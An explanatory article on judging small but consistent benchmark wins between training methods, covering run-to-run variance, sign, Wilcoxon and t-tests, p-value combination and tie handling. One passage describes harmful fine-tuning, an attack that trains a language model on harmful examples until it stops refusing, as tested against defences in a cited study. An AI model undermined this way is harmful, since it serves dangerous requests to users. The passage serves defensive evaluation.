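# Consistent but small differences between training methods in robustness benchmarks: how to judge a recurring ranking

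## What does it mean for one training method to rank above another?

A robustness benchmark tests how well a machine-learning model performs when its inputs differ from the data it learned from, because circumstances have changed, something has damaged the input, or an adversary chose it. Researchers use these benchmarks to compare training methods, such as using a particular loss function, altering the training data, or fine-tuning an existing model in a certain way. The usual baseline is ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), which minimizes average error on the pooled training data. In these comparisons, the same method often scores slightly higher on test after test, by margins no larger than the difference between two training runs of the same model.

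The invented results below have that form. They compare methods A and B in ten settings, each a combination of data set, type of shift or attack, and base model. Each score is the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five runs (a run is one complete training of a model).

| Setting | Method A | Method B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.4 | 70.8 | +0.6 |
| 2 | 64.9 | 64.5 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 58.2 | 57.5 | +0.7 |
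| 4 | 83.1 | 82.6 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 45.7 | 46.0 | −0.3 |
| 6 | 77.3 | 76.8 | +0.5 |
| 7 | 52.6 | 52.0 | +0.6 |
| 8 | 68.0 | 67.6 | +0.4 |
| 9 | 39.8 | 40.0 | −0.2 |
| 10 | 61.5 | 60.7 | +0.8 |

A leads in eight settings, by a little over half a point on average, and trails in two. Its average lead over all ten is 0.4 points. Suppose also that, in any one setting, single runs of either method vary around their average by about 0.6 points. Whether a reader may conclude that A is the better method depends on what "better" means and on how a score like 71.4 was produced.

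### What the benchmarks measure

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, built fifteen tests of it from real records. In one, a model is trained to predict whether pupils will answer their next question correctly, then tested on pupils from other schools. A well-tuned baseline lost 34.5 points of accuracy on that test, but only 1.25 when predicting incomes in regions it wasn't trained on.

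Image corruption is easier to produce on demand. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption, such as Gaussian noise, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large photo collection. Each type has five levels of severity, making 75 distinct corruptions.

An adversarial attack searches for a small change to the input that causes the model to make a mistake. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the public leaderboard RobustBench records each model's accuracy on unaltered images and its accuracy under AutoAttack, a combination of four attack methods. In one RobustBench category, the attack may change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of the full range.

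For language models, the hostile input may simply be a harmful request. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) tests chatbots with prompts from 12 hazard categories, such as violent crimes and privacy, and reports the percentage of responses that violate a written standard, so lower is better. A panel of language models judges the responses, so some of the judgments are wrong.

Ranking training methods is difficult because all four tests score a finished model, while a claim about a method concerns the models it would tend to produce, including ones nobody trained.

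### The layers behind one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's test items as a random sample from a much larger unseen population of questions. If a model answers a proportion p of n independent items correctly, the standard error from this sampling is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 71.4% on 10,000 items, that gives √(0.714 × 0.286 / 10,000), or 0.45 percentage points; on 1,000 items it gives 1.43 points. Language models add further noise because the same model can answer the same question differently on a second try. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models are compared on the same questions, this noise in the answers usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions.

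Results also depend on the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the initial weights and the order of the training data. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same image classifier 60,000 times, changing only the seed. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points across runs, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. When Jordan split the test set in two, the quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. Their higher scores therefore came mostly from a chance fit to particular test items, not from better models.

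That reassuring result does not necessarily extend to robustness tests. Jordan names distribution shift as an exception, where runs that differ only in seed do differ in real quality. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) shows that a robustness score can vary widely across seeds even when accuracy barely changes. Le and Cao trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits, then counted the test images for which a verification program could prove that no perturbation of a given size would change the network's answer. Across seeds, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, while the proportion of provably safe images had a standard deviation of 28.9 points at the perturbation size where it varied most. The study is small (ten seeds, 100 images), and Le and Cao stopped training each network once it reached 99.4%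 accuracy, which itself keeps the accuracies close together.

The choice of seed can also have a large effect on plain accuracy. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a language model on Greek reasoning three times with different seeds and got accuracies of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than any difference between data sets or training recipes that they had interpreted until then.

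Scores depend on the hyperparameter search as well as the seed. In this search, a researcher sets the learning rate and other adjustable quantities by trial and error, and an equally careful second search may settle on different values. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, repeated whole searches on five tasks and found that this changed the scores about as much, on average, as varying the random initial weights did. Resampling the data changed them most. Fresh training data can even change the order of two methods because, as *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) points out, some methods suffer more than others from mislabelled examples.

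The outermost layers are the base model (the network that training starts from) and the data set. Changing either one can change which method is truly better, and running more seeds in the old setting would not show this. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave nine methods the same tuning procedure and three seeds each. MBCD had the highest average at recognizing kitchen activities from video and sound, with 64.87% against 59.78% for ERM, but it came last at diagnosing faults in motors, with 69.14% against 69.90% for ERM.

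The choice of attack can reverse the ranking of two training methods even when the trained networks stay the same. In *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), LIET leads NuAT by 1.36 points under a ten-step attack but trails it by 0.11 under AutoAttack.

### Standard deviation and standard error

Repeated runs yield two numbers that readers easily confuse. Suppose that the 71.4 in the first row of the invented table is the average of these five runs:

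70.8, 71.6, 71.2, 72.3, 71.1

Their differences from the average are −0.6, +0.2, −0.2, +0.9 and −0.3, and the squares sum to 1.34. Dividing by 4 (one less than the number of runs) and taking the square root gives the standard deviation, 0.58 points. This is the run-to-run variation, or how far a single run typically lands from the average.

The standard error measures how uncertain the average is. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 0.58/√5 = 0.26 points. With twenty runs, the standard error would fall to 0.13, but the standard deviation would stay near 0.58 because adding runs does not reduce the variation between them. A "±" in a results table can mean either quantity. Pan and Yao report standard deviations over three runs, so their ± 0.18 for NuAT under AutoAttack corresponds to a standard error of about 0.10.

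If method B's runs vary as much as method A's, the difference between their averages in the first row has a standard error of √(0.26² + 0.26²) = 0.37 points. The observed difference of 0.6 points is 1.6 times the standard error. Researchers commonly require about twice the standard error, so this row alone isn't enough to establish which method is better, and most of the other rows provide weaker evidence.

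### Margins, pairs and p-values

A method's rank is its position when the methods are ordered by score. The margin between two methods is the difference between their scores, in the benchmark's units. A rank doesn't show the margin, so a method ranks first whether it leads by 0.1 points or by 10.

Each margin in the last column of the table is a paired comparison of A and B under the same conditions. Wang compares this to an exam, where a lead of ten points means more if both candidates sat the same paper. A's scores run from 39.8 to 83.1 across the settings, with a standard deviation of 13.6 points, because some settings are much harder than others. Testing A on five settings and B on the other five would mostly show which settings were hard. The margins vary far less, from −0.3 to +0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.37, because subtracting one score from the other removes the difficulty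 that A and B share.

The same thing happens at the level of test items. Miller gives the variance (the squared standard deviation) of a difference as

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

where the covariance, Cov, is positive if the two models tend to find the same items hard. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores, pairing cuts the variance in half. Seeds are less obliging. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* observes that one seed may have very different effects under two methods, so giving both methods seed 42 does not ensure that they share its luck.

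To test whether chance could have produced a set of margins, a researcher starts with the null hypothesis that the methods do not differ. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if that hypothesis is true.

*A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature-Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (Gupta and Sethi, 2026) compares ERM with HyperDG, a method that rescales a network's internal features during training. The comparison used four image data sets, with four test domains per data set and four seeds. ERM won on all four data sets, by 1.01, 0.77, 1.69 and 2.96 points. If the methods did not differ, each margin would be equally likely to favor either one, so there would be 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 equally likely patterns of wins. Two of them are as one-sided as the observed result: ERM winning all four, and HyperDG winning all four.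 The p-value is therefore 2/16 = 0.125. This is the lowest p-value the test can give with four data sets, however large the margins, so it cannot reach the customary threshold of 0.05.

A p-value of 0.125 is calculated on the assumption that the methods are equal, so it does not mean there is a 12.5% chance that they are. Missing the threshold does not show that they are equal either. ERM's lead averaged 1.61 points, and Gupta and Sethi conclude only that they have no adequate evidence of a difference.

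### Four claims in one ranking

"A ranks above B" can carry four separate claims:

1. The difference is more than chance.
2. It holds in new settings.
3. The training method causes it.
4. It is large enough to matter.

Gupta and Sethi carefully separate these four. The p-value of 0.125 concerns the first. On the second, they claim only an average over their four data sets, which they chose for variety rather than at random from a wider population. On the third, they report that HyperDG's code passes data through the network six times per update, compared with once for ERM, and that this alters the running statistics the network uses to normalize its features. The 1.61-point gap therefore reflects every difference between the two implementations, not just the rescaling. On the fourth, they set a practical-equivalence range of one point either way, within which differences are too small to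 affect a decision. Two variants of HyperDG differed by 0.13 points on average, and an equivalence test placed that difference inside the range (p = 0.003). Although the 1.61-point gap could still be due to chance, there is good evidence that the difference between the variants is negligible.

Consistency, here eight wins in ten, bears mainly on the first two claims. If A and B were equal, each should win about half the time, and the more lopsided the count, the harder it is to attribute to luck. The sign test uses only this count, not the margins. It assumes that the ten rows are independent, but rows that share a data set or a base model may not be.

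Wins in ten different settings also give some reason to expect a win in an eleventh, provided that it resembles the first ten, which it often does not. Gardner and colleagues ran 19 methods on their benchmark and found none that consistently beat the baselines. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), which introduced ImageNet-C, advises against training directly on the test's corruption types, because researchers would then overestimate how robust the model is. A method developed that way could win on all 75 ImageNet-C corruptions and still lose on a type of corruption it wasn't trained on.

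Consistency helps much less with the third claim. If A's developers tuned A for longer than B, the extra tuning may raise A's score in every row and so produce the same regularity that makes chance an unlikely explanation.

The fourth claim depends on the size of the lead. A lead of 0.4 points is four more correct answers per thousand inputs, and whether that justifies a switch depends on how serious an error is and how much method A costs to run. A lead of 0.05 points in all ten settings would be more consistent than the one in the table, but it would amount to only one extra correct answer per two thousand inputs. Bouthillier and colleagues note that a large enough sample can make any difference statistically significant, so they ask that a result also be "meaningful". The size of a lead also affects how easily chance could explain it. A five-point lead in the first row would be more than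 thirteen standard errors, which would be strong enough evidence against chance without the other nine rows. A half-point lead in a single row is not, so the evidence has to come from the lead recurring across rows.

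## Why can many small wins be strong evidence?

If two methods are equally good, each is equally likely to win in any given setting, so one is unlikely to keep beating the other across many settings. The sign test uses only the numbers of wins and losses to calculate how likely such a one-sided record would be by chance.

### Wins as coin tosses

Suppose that methods A and B are equally good in every setting. Differences in seeds and test items will still put one of them ahead each time, but A and B are equally likely to be the lucky one. If the comparisons are also independent, meaning that the winner of one gives no clue to the winner of another, then n comparisons without ties behave like n tosses of a fair coin. There are 2ⁿ possible sequences of wins and losses, all equally likely, and C(n, k) = n!/(k!(n − k)!) of them contain exactly k wins for A. The probability of k wins is therefore

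P(k) = C(n, k)/2ⁿ,

which is the binomial distribution with probability one half.

Say that A wins 15 comparisons out of 20. Twenty tosses have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, and these are the ones at least as favorable to A:

| Wins for A | Number of sequences |
|---|---|
| 15 | 15,504 |
| 16 | 4,845 |
| 17 | 1,140 |
| 18 | 190 |
| 19 | 20 |
| 20 | 1 |
| Total | 21,700 |

Dividing 21,700 by 1,048,576 gives 0.0207. Fifteen or more wins for B would have been just as surprising, so the two-sided test doubles this figure to give p = 0.041. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but with 14 wins, p would be 0.115.

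The number of comparisons matters as much as the share of wins. Winning three quarters of the time gives p = 0.289 with 8 comparisons, 0.041 with 20 and 0.002 with 40. If two methods are equally good, each should win about half of n comparisons, with a standard deviation of √n/2, which grows more slowly than n. Fifteen wins in 20 is therefore 2.2 standard deviations above the expected 10, while 30 wins in 40 is 3.2 above the expected 20. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) uses the same reasoning to give a rule of thumb that a method is significantly better if it wins at least about n/2 + √n comparisons. For 20 data sets that comes to 14.5, so 15 wins are enough.

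The ten invented results are not significant at the 0.05 level. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses, 45 + 10 + 1 = 56 contain eight or more wins for A, so the two-sided p-value is 112/1,024, or 0.109. Nine wins would have given 0.021. Even a method that wins in every setting needs at least six settings to get below 0.05, because five wins in five give p = 0.0625.

### Counting only the significant wins

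Some researchers object that a win by a fraction of a point is probably luck and should not count, so they test each data set separately and count only the statistically significant wins. Demšar reviewed the papers that compared learning algorithms at a leading machine-learning conference between 1999 and 2003, and found such counts in 4% to 16% of them, depending on the year.

Demšar answers the objection with a thought experiment that compares two algorithms on a thousand independent data sets. A scores higher than B on every one, but the difference is never significant. Anyone who counts only significant wins must report none for either algorithm. Yet luck could easily explain any one of these results but could not plausibly explain all thousand. The sign test gives a two-sided p-value of 2/2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻³⁰¹.

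Non-significant wins shouldn't be discarded, because a significance test can't separate lucky wins from genuine ones. A p-value measures only how unusual a result would be if the methods were equal. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of two medical trials that both find a difference of exactly 3 between treatments. The standard error is 2 in one trial and 1 in the other, so the p-values are 0.13 and 0.003. A count of significant results would record a disagreement even though both trials found the same difference. The threshold also separates results that are practically the same. As *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* points out, a study with p = 0.049 is counted in full while one with p = 0.051 is left out.

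Statisticians who combine the results of many studies call this practice vote counting. Viechtbauer (2016) describes the usual procedure as sorting the studies into significantly positive, significantly negative and not significant, then declaring the largest group the winner. A more damaging criticism comes from Larry Hedges and Ingram Olkin, who showed in 1985 that when each study has low power (a low probability of detecting a real effect), the chance that this procedure misses the effect approaches 100% as the number of studies grows.

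Suppose A is truly better in every setting, by exactly one standard error of the measured margin. A then scores higher in 84% of settings, but its lead exceeds 1.96 standard errors, the threshold for significance, in only 17%. With few settings, significant wins could still be the largest group by chance, but with many, the proportions settle near their true values and "not significant" is by far the most common result. The table compares this procedure with a sign test on all the wins.

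| Settings | Chance that significant wins form the largest group | Chance that the sign test finds A better (p < 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 51% |
| 20 | 0.01% | 92% |

As evidence accumulates, vote counting by significance becomes less reliable, while counting by direction becomes more reliable. McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for medical reviews, call vote counting by significance "unacceptable" but accept counting by direction, followed by a sign test, when a review has nothing more to work with. Counting significant results can work if the studies are large and the effect is at least moderate, since most studies then detect it. But a count is unnecessary in those cases, and they rarely include small margins on robustness benchmarks.

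### Adding up weak evidence

The sign test treats a win by a hair and a win by ten standard errors alike. A researcher who knows how strong each result is can do better by combining the results directly. Stouffer's method starts by dividing each margin by its standard error, which gives a z-score. If the methods are equal, each z-score follows the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1), at least approximately. The sum of k independent z-scores then has a variance of k, so dividing the sum by √k produces another standard normal quantity:

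Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_k)/√k.

If ten independent results each favor A with z = 1, each has a two-sided p-value of 0.32, which is far from significant. Combined, they give Z = 10/√10 = 3.16, with a two-sided p-value of 0.0016. The combined result is stronger because the ten differences add up to 10 standard errors, while the noise in their sum grows only by a factor of √10, since random errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

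An older alternative is Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values. If there is no effect in any of the k studies, then −2(ln p₁ + … + ln p_k) follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. Greenland and colleagues use it to show that five studies with p = 0.10, none of them significant, have a combined p-value of 0.01. This combined p-value measures the evidence against a shared null hypothesis. For a claim that one particular method is better, McKenzie and Brennan require one-sided p-values that all refer to the same direction. A two-sided p-value is the same whether A or B is ahead, so three strong results for A and three for B would produce a small combined p-value even though together they don't favor either method.

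Fisher's method is more sensitive to a few very small p-values, while Stouffer's is more sensitive to evidence spread evenly over many comparisons. For the ten results with z = 1, each one-sided p-value is 0.159. The combined p-value is 0.012 with Fisher's method and 0.0008 with Stouffer's. Stouffer's method therefore has the advantage when wins are small and repeated. The CBU statistics Wiki page *Combining p-values by Stouffer's (preferred) and Fisher's (legacy) methods* also labels Stouffer's method as the preferred one.

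A weighted version of Stouffer's method multiplies each z-score by a weight wᵢ and divides the sum by √(w₁² + … + w_k²), so that a comparison based on twenty runs can count for more than one based on three. *Optimally weighted Z test* describes 2005 simulations by the biologist Michael Whitlock in which the weighted version did better than both Fisher's method and the unweighted version. Whitlock assumed that all the samples shared the same true effect, in which case the ideal would be to pool the raw data and run one test. The simulations measured how closely each method approximated that test.

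None of these methods shows that A wins consistently. Nine results with z = 0 and one with z = 10 also give Z = 3.16, even though all the evidence comes from one setting. McKenzie and Brennan accordingly describe combining p-values as a way to test whether there is an effect in at least one study. To judge whether the advantage recurs, a reader still has to look at the separate results.

### From margin to win rate

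How often should a slightly better method win? Let d be A's true average advantage and s the standard deviation of the paired differences (A's score minus B's) from one comparison to the next. If these differences follow a normal distribution, A wins whenever a draw from that distribution is above zero. Zero lies d/s standard deviations below the average, so

probability that A wins = Φ(d/s),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal quantity is less than x.

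| d/s | A's win rate | Expected wins in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 54% | 10.8 |
| 0.25 | 60% | 12.0 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 13.8 |
| 1 | 84% | 16.8 |
| 2 | 98% | 19.5 |

A method whose average advantage is half the standard deviation of the margin wins 69% of the time. If the advantage equals the standard deviation, the method wins 84% of the time, often enough to look dominant. In the ten invented results, the average margin is 0.4 points and the standard deviation is 0.37, so the formula predicts a win rate of 86%, close to the eight wins in ten. A method can therefore keep winning by less than the difference between two training runs.

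The variation s includes luck within a setting and real differences between settings. Averaging over more runs reduces the luck, which raises the better method's win rate even though the methods stay the same. Suppose A's true advantage is 0.4 points in every setting and single-run scores for each method have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 0.6 × √2 = 0.85 points, so A wins with probability Φ(0.4/0.85), or 68%. If each score is an average of five runs, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.38 points and A wins 85% of the time. With twenty runs per score, it falls to 0.19 points and A wins 98% of the time.

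*Misuse of the sign test in narrative synthesis of evidence* (Nikolakopoulos, 2020) gives the same relationship for medical studies, written as Φ(√N·δ), where N is the number of patients and δ is the true effect in units of the variation between patients. In both fields, the win rate depends on the amount of data in each comparison. A record of 19 wins in 20 may come from a large advantage measured with few runs or a small advantage measured with many.

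### Sign test, Wilcoxon test and paired t-test

The sign test gives the invented results a p-value of 0.109, but it ignores the size of each win or loss. A's two losses, by 0.3 and 0.2 points, are the smallest of the ten margins. Two other common tests for paired results take the size of the margins into account.

The paired t-test compares the average margin with its standard error. The margins average 0.40 points with a standard deviation of 0.365, so the standard error is 0.365/√10 = 0.115 and t = 0.40/0.115 = 3.46. For ten pairs (nine degrees of freedom) that gives p = 0.007.

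The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the order of the margins but not their exact size. The researcher ranks the ten margins from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, then adds up the ranks of each method's wins. B's wins have ranks 1 and 2, which sum to 3, and A's have the other ranks, which sum to 52. If each margin were equally likely to favor A or B and no two margins were the same size, 5 of the 1,024 possible patterns of signs would give B a rank sum of 3 or less: no wins, a single win with rank 1, 2 or 3, or two wins with ranks 1 and 2. Including the 5 patterns that would give A such a low sum makes p = 10/1,024, or 0.010, which matches standard tables. An exact count that allows for the equal margins in this example gives 0.008.

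| | Sign test | Wilcoxon test | Paired t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information used | Who won | Who won, and the order of the margins by size | The margins themselves |
| Null hypothesis | Each method is equally likely to win | The margins are symmetric around zero | The average margin is zero |
| What it assumes about margins | Nothing | A larger margin counts for more, whatever the setting | A point is worth the same in every setting; with few settings, margins are roughly normal |
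| p for the ten invented results | 0.109 | 0.010 | 0.007 |

Demšar doubts that the t-test's assumptions hold in machine learning. One is that margins are comparable across data sets. A gain from 95% to 96% accuracy removes a fifth of the errors, while a gain from 40% to 41% removes a sixtieth, yet an average margin treats them as equal. Another is that the differences are normally distributed. This matters most in small samples, where normality checks are least likely to detect a violation.

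A third problem is outliers. Suppose that A's best margin in the invented results were 8.0 points instead of 0.8. The average margin would rise from 0.40 to 1.12, but the standard deviation would rise more, from 0.37 to 2.44, so t would fall to 1.45 and p would rise from 0.007 to 0.18. The Wilcoxon result would stay the same, because the largest margin already had the highest rank. Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon test for comparing two methods over several data sets.

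Demšar illustrates it with two versions of C4.5, a program that builds decision trees. One sets m, the minimum number of training examples in a leaf of the tree, to zero. The other tunes m on the training data. The score is AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. These are the differences on 14 data sets, with a plus sign where the tuned version did better:

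| Data set | Difference in AUC | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 0.000 | 1.5 |
| Mushroom | 0.000 | 1.5 |
| Adult (sample) | +0.005 | 3.5 |
| Iris | −0.005 | 3.5 |
| Ionosphere | +0.006 | 5 |
| Liver disorders | +0.007 | 6 |
| Breast cancer | −0.008 | 7 |
| Voting | +0.009 | 8 |
| Breast cancer Wisconsin | +0.017 | 9 |
| Wine | +0.021 | 10 |
| Primary tumor | +0.022 | 11 |
| CMC | +0.033 | 12 |
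| Rheum | +0.047 | 13 |
| Lymphography | +0.063 | 14 |

Differences of equal size share the average of the ranks they occupy, and Demšar gives each version one of the two ties. The tuned version's ranks then sum to 93 and the untuned version's to 12. The ranks from 1 to 14 total 105, so two equal versions would be expected to get 52.5 each. For 14 data sets, the published critical value is 21, which means the result is significant at the 0.05 level if the smaller sum is no larger than that. The smaller sum here is 12, so Demšar rejects the hypothesis that the versions perform equally well. A normal approximation puts the p-value at about 0.011.

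The sign test is less decisive here. Counting one of the ties as a win, the tuned version won on 11 of the 14 data sets. That is significant at the 0.05 level according to Demšar's table of critical values, but the exact binomial p-value is 2 × 470/16,384 = 0.057. Unlike the ranks, the count doesn't reflect that the untuned version's two wins were small and the tuned version's biggest wins were much larger.

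Since the three tests have different null hypotheses, they can reach different conclusions from the same data. If A beats B by 0.1 points in 15 settings and loses by 2 points in the other five, the sign test favors A (p = 0.041). The average margin is −0.43 points, and the t-test leans toward B (p = 0.056). The Wilcoxon rank sums are 120 for A and 90 for B, which is no clear difference. All three results are correct, because A wins more often but B has the higher average. A method that helps slightly against most corruptions and fails badly against a few would produce such results, and a user choosing between A and B would have to decide whether frequent wins or a higher average matters more.

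When the margins are normally distributed, the sign test detects a real advantage less often than tests that use the size of the margins. Suppose that the true advantage is half the standard deviation of the margins (d/s = 0.5) and that there are 20 independent comparisons. The sign test needs at least 15 wins for significance, and a method with a win rate of 69% gets that many only 38% of the time, so even with 20 comparisons, a non-significant count is weak evidence that two methods are equal. The paired t-test detects the same advantage 56% of the time, and the Wilcoxon test does almost as well. With heavy-tailed margins, where extreme values are more common than under a normal distribution, the sign test can be the more powerful one.

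### When a winning record misleads

All of these calculations assume that the comparisons are independent. In the coin-toss argument, each further win halves the probability of an unbroken record, which is justified only if the win adds new information. If 20 comparisons were really five results, each reported four times, the lowest possible sign-test p-value would be 0.0625, not 0.000002. The calculations also assume that nobody selected the settings by their outcome. Greenland and colleagues stress that a p-value tests all the assumptions behind it at once, so a very small one may mean that the methods differ or that the researchers reported only the settings where A did well.

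Nikolakopoulos raises a different objection, which applies even when the comparisons are independent and nobody has selected them. The binomial distribution assumes the same win probability in every comparison. This holds under the null hypothesis, where each probability is one half, but a real advantage is likely to vary between studies. Nikolakopoulos imagines twelve studies. In ten of them a treatment is slightly beneficial, with a 55% chance of a positive result, and in the other two it is clearly harmful, with a 5% chance. The expected number of positive results is only 10 × 0.55 + 2 × 0.05 = 5.6, which is less than half. The probability of concluding from the sign test that the treatment is harmful is 0.025, and the probability of concluding that it is beneficial is 0.005, so the wrong conclusion is five times as likely as the right one.

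Nikolakopoulos concedes that the example is extreme, and the test still protects against false alarms when there is no difference in any setting. But the example limits what we can conclude from a significant count, which is evidence against the hypothesis that A and B are equal in every setting, not an estimate of how many settings favor A. The count also depends on the size of the advantage in each setting and the precision of each comparison. If one method failed badly in a few settings of a benchmark, we would see this in the separate margins but not in the count.

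A count of wins also doesn't show how large the advantage is. With 15 wins in 20, the 95% confidence interval for A's win rate runs from 53% to 89% (by the Wilson method, one of two that McKenzie and Brennan suggest). If the margins are normally distributed, the formula Φ(d/s) converts this to an advantage between 0.08 and 1.2 times s. With s = 0.37 points, as in the invented results, the advantage would be between 0.03 and 0.45 points. With s = 3.7 points, the same 15 wins would give a range of 0.3 to 4.5 points. For this reason, Bushman and Wang (2009), in *Vote-Counting Procedures In Meta-Analysis*, advise against relying on counts alone if any of the studies reports enough to estimate the size of the effect. Benchmark papers nearly always do, since the scores that determine each winner also give the margin.

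## How should ties be counted?

The sign test needs a winner in every comparison, but methods often tie. Suppose method A beats method B in nine settings, loses in one and ties in ten. Dropping the ties leaves nine wins in ten and a two-sided p-value of 0.021. Giving each method half of the ties makes it 14 wins in 20, and the p-value rises to 0.115. Both procedures are common. The right choice depends on what caused the ties and what the researcher wants to know.

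### Exact ties and practical ties

In an exact tie, the two recorded scores are identical. In a practical tie, they differ by less than a threshold fixed beforehand.

Small test sets produce many exact ties because they allow only a few possible scores. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) compared three defences against harmful fine-tuning, an attack in which someone trains a language model on harmful examples until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The paper measured refusals on ten prompts, so every score is a multiple of 10%. After the attack, the model with the Booster-Only defence refused 50% of the prompts and the one with VaccineBooster refused 20%. A second VaccineBooster model, trained with identical settings, refused 40%, a difference of only two responses from the first.

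The 30-point gap between the two defences comes from ten prompts, of which Booster-Only refused five and VaccineBooster refused two. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would divide seven refusals at least this unevenly between two groups of ten, gives p = 0.35. Akram and colleagues estimate that they would need about forty prompts per defence to separate rates of 50% and 20%, and several hundred to separate 50% and 40%. A paired test would not find a significant difference either. Both models answered the same ten prompts, so the evidence for a difference would be strongest if Booster-Only refused the two prompts that VaccineBooster refused and three more. Booster-Only would then have three wins, no losses and seven ties, and a sign test that leaves out the ties would give p = 0.25.

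On a coarse scale, ties can easily occur by chance. If two models independently refuse each prompt with probability one half, they get the same score 18% of the time on ten prompts but only 1.8% of the time on a thousand.

Other exact ties occur at the floor or ceiling of a scale. Before the attack, all three defences in this study had a refusal rate of 100%. The ten prompts were too easy to separate them, so the tie doesn't show that they were equally robust. *Statistical Models for the Analysis of Optimization Algorithms with Benchmark Functions* (2020) describes the same situation for search algorithms, where two algorithms tie only if both find the best possible solution.

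Rounding can also turn a small win into a tie. Wainer (2022), in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, prints the accuracies of several classification programs on 20 data sets to three decimals. Two of the programs, LightGBM and XGBoost, have the same printed accuracy on six data sets, but Wainer counts only three ties. Both programs score 1.000 on three of the six, so those are almost certainly the real ties and the other three come from rounding.

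How to treat a tie depends on its cause. A rounding tie has a winner, which can be found in the full scores. A ceiling tie gives almost no information about which method is better, so an easier or harder test would be more useful. A practical tie is itself a finding that the choice of method made little difference in that setting.

### What question does each rule answer?

The rules for counting ties give very different results for nine wins, one loss and ten ties:

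| Rule | Count for A | Question | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 9 of 10 | When there is a winner, is it more often the same method? | 0.021 |
| Model ties as a third outcome | 9 wins, 1 loss, 10 ties | The same, allowing for how often ties occur | 0.017 |
| Split ties | 14 of 20 | The same, with ties counted as support for equality | 0.115 |
| Count ties as non-wins | 9 of 20 | Does one method win in more than half of all settings? | 0.75 |

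Textbooks usually advise dropping ties, but the p-value then stays the same however many ties there are. In an example from University of Minnesota course notes, 21 wins in 25 comparisons give a one-sided p-value of 0.00046. Adding a million ties doesn't change the p-value, even though the two treatments now give the same result in nearly every case. According to the notes, the test is valid for the question of which treatment wins more often, but this is rarely what a researcher wants to know.

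*On Zeroes in Sign and Signed Rank Tests* (Dey, Manjourides and Randles, 2019) recommends dropping ties when the question is whether increases or decreases are more common. When the question is what a typical result looks like, it recommends keeping them and testing whether the median difference is zero. The median can be above zero only if method A wins at least half of all comparisons, so a tie counts against A just as a loss does. In the paper's example, a drug raised the heart rate of 15 patients, lowered it in three and left it unchanged in two. Dropping the ties gives p = 0.0075, and the median test gives p = 0.022. With twelve unchanged patients instead of two, the first p-value would stay at 0.0075 and the second would rise to 0.57.

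Splitting the ties evenly between the two methods is a compromise. Demšar recommends it on the ground that ties support the null hypothesis, and leaves out one tie if their number is odd. Splitting doesn't reduce A's lead, since nine wins in ten are four more than the expected five, and 14 in 20 are four more than the expected ten. But it raises the estimate of noise. The number of heads has a standard deviation of 1.58 in ten coin tosses and 2.24 in twenty, so the same lead is 2.5 standard deviations if ties are dropped and 1.8 if they are split. The ten ties contributed no noise, however, because each added exactly half a win to both sides.

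Splitting ties between the two methods makes the sign test stricter than its nominal threshold. If two equally good methods tie half the time, a split-tie sign test on 20 comparisons at the 0.05 level finds a difference in only 0.2% of cases, compared with 4.1% if there are no ties. The test is also less likely to detect a real advantage.

Bian, McAleer and Wong (2010), in *A Trinomial Test for Paired Data When There are Many Ties*, instead treat a tie as a third outcome with its own probability p₀, which they estimate from the share of ties in the data. Their statistic is the number of wins minus the number of losses. If the methods are equally likely to win, it has mean zero and variance n(1 − p₀), so more ties mean a smaller variance. In the example, A's lead is 8 and the variance is 20 × 0.5 = 10. The exact calculation gives p = 0.017.

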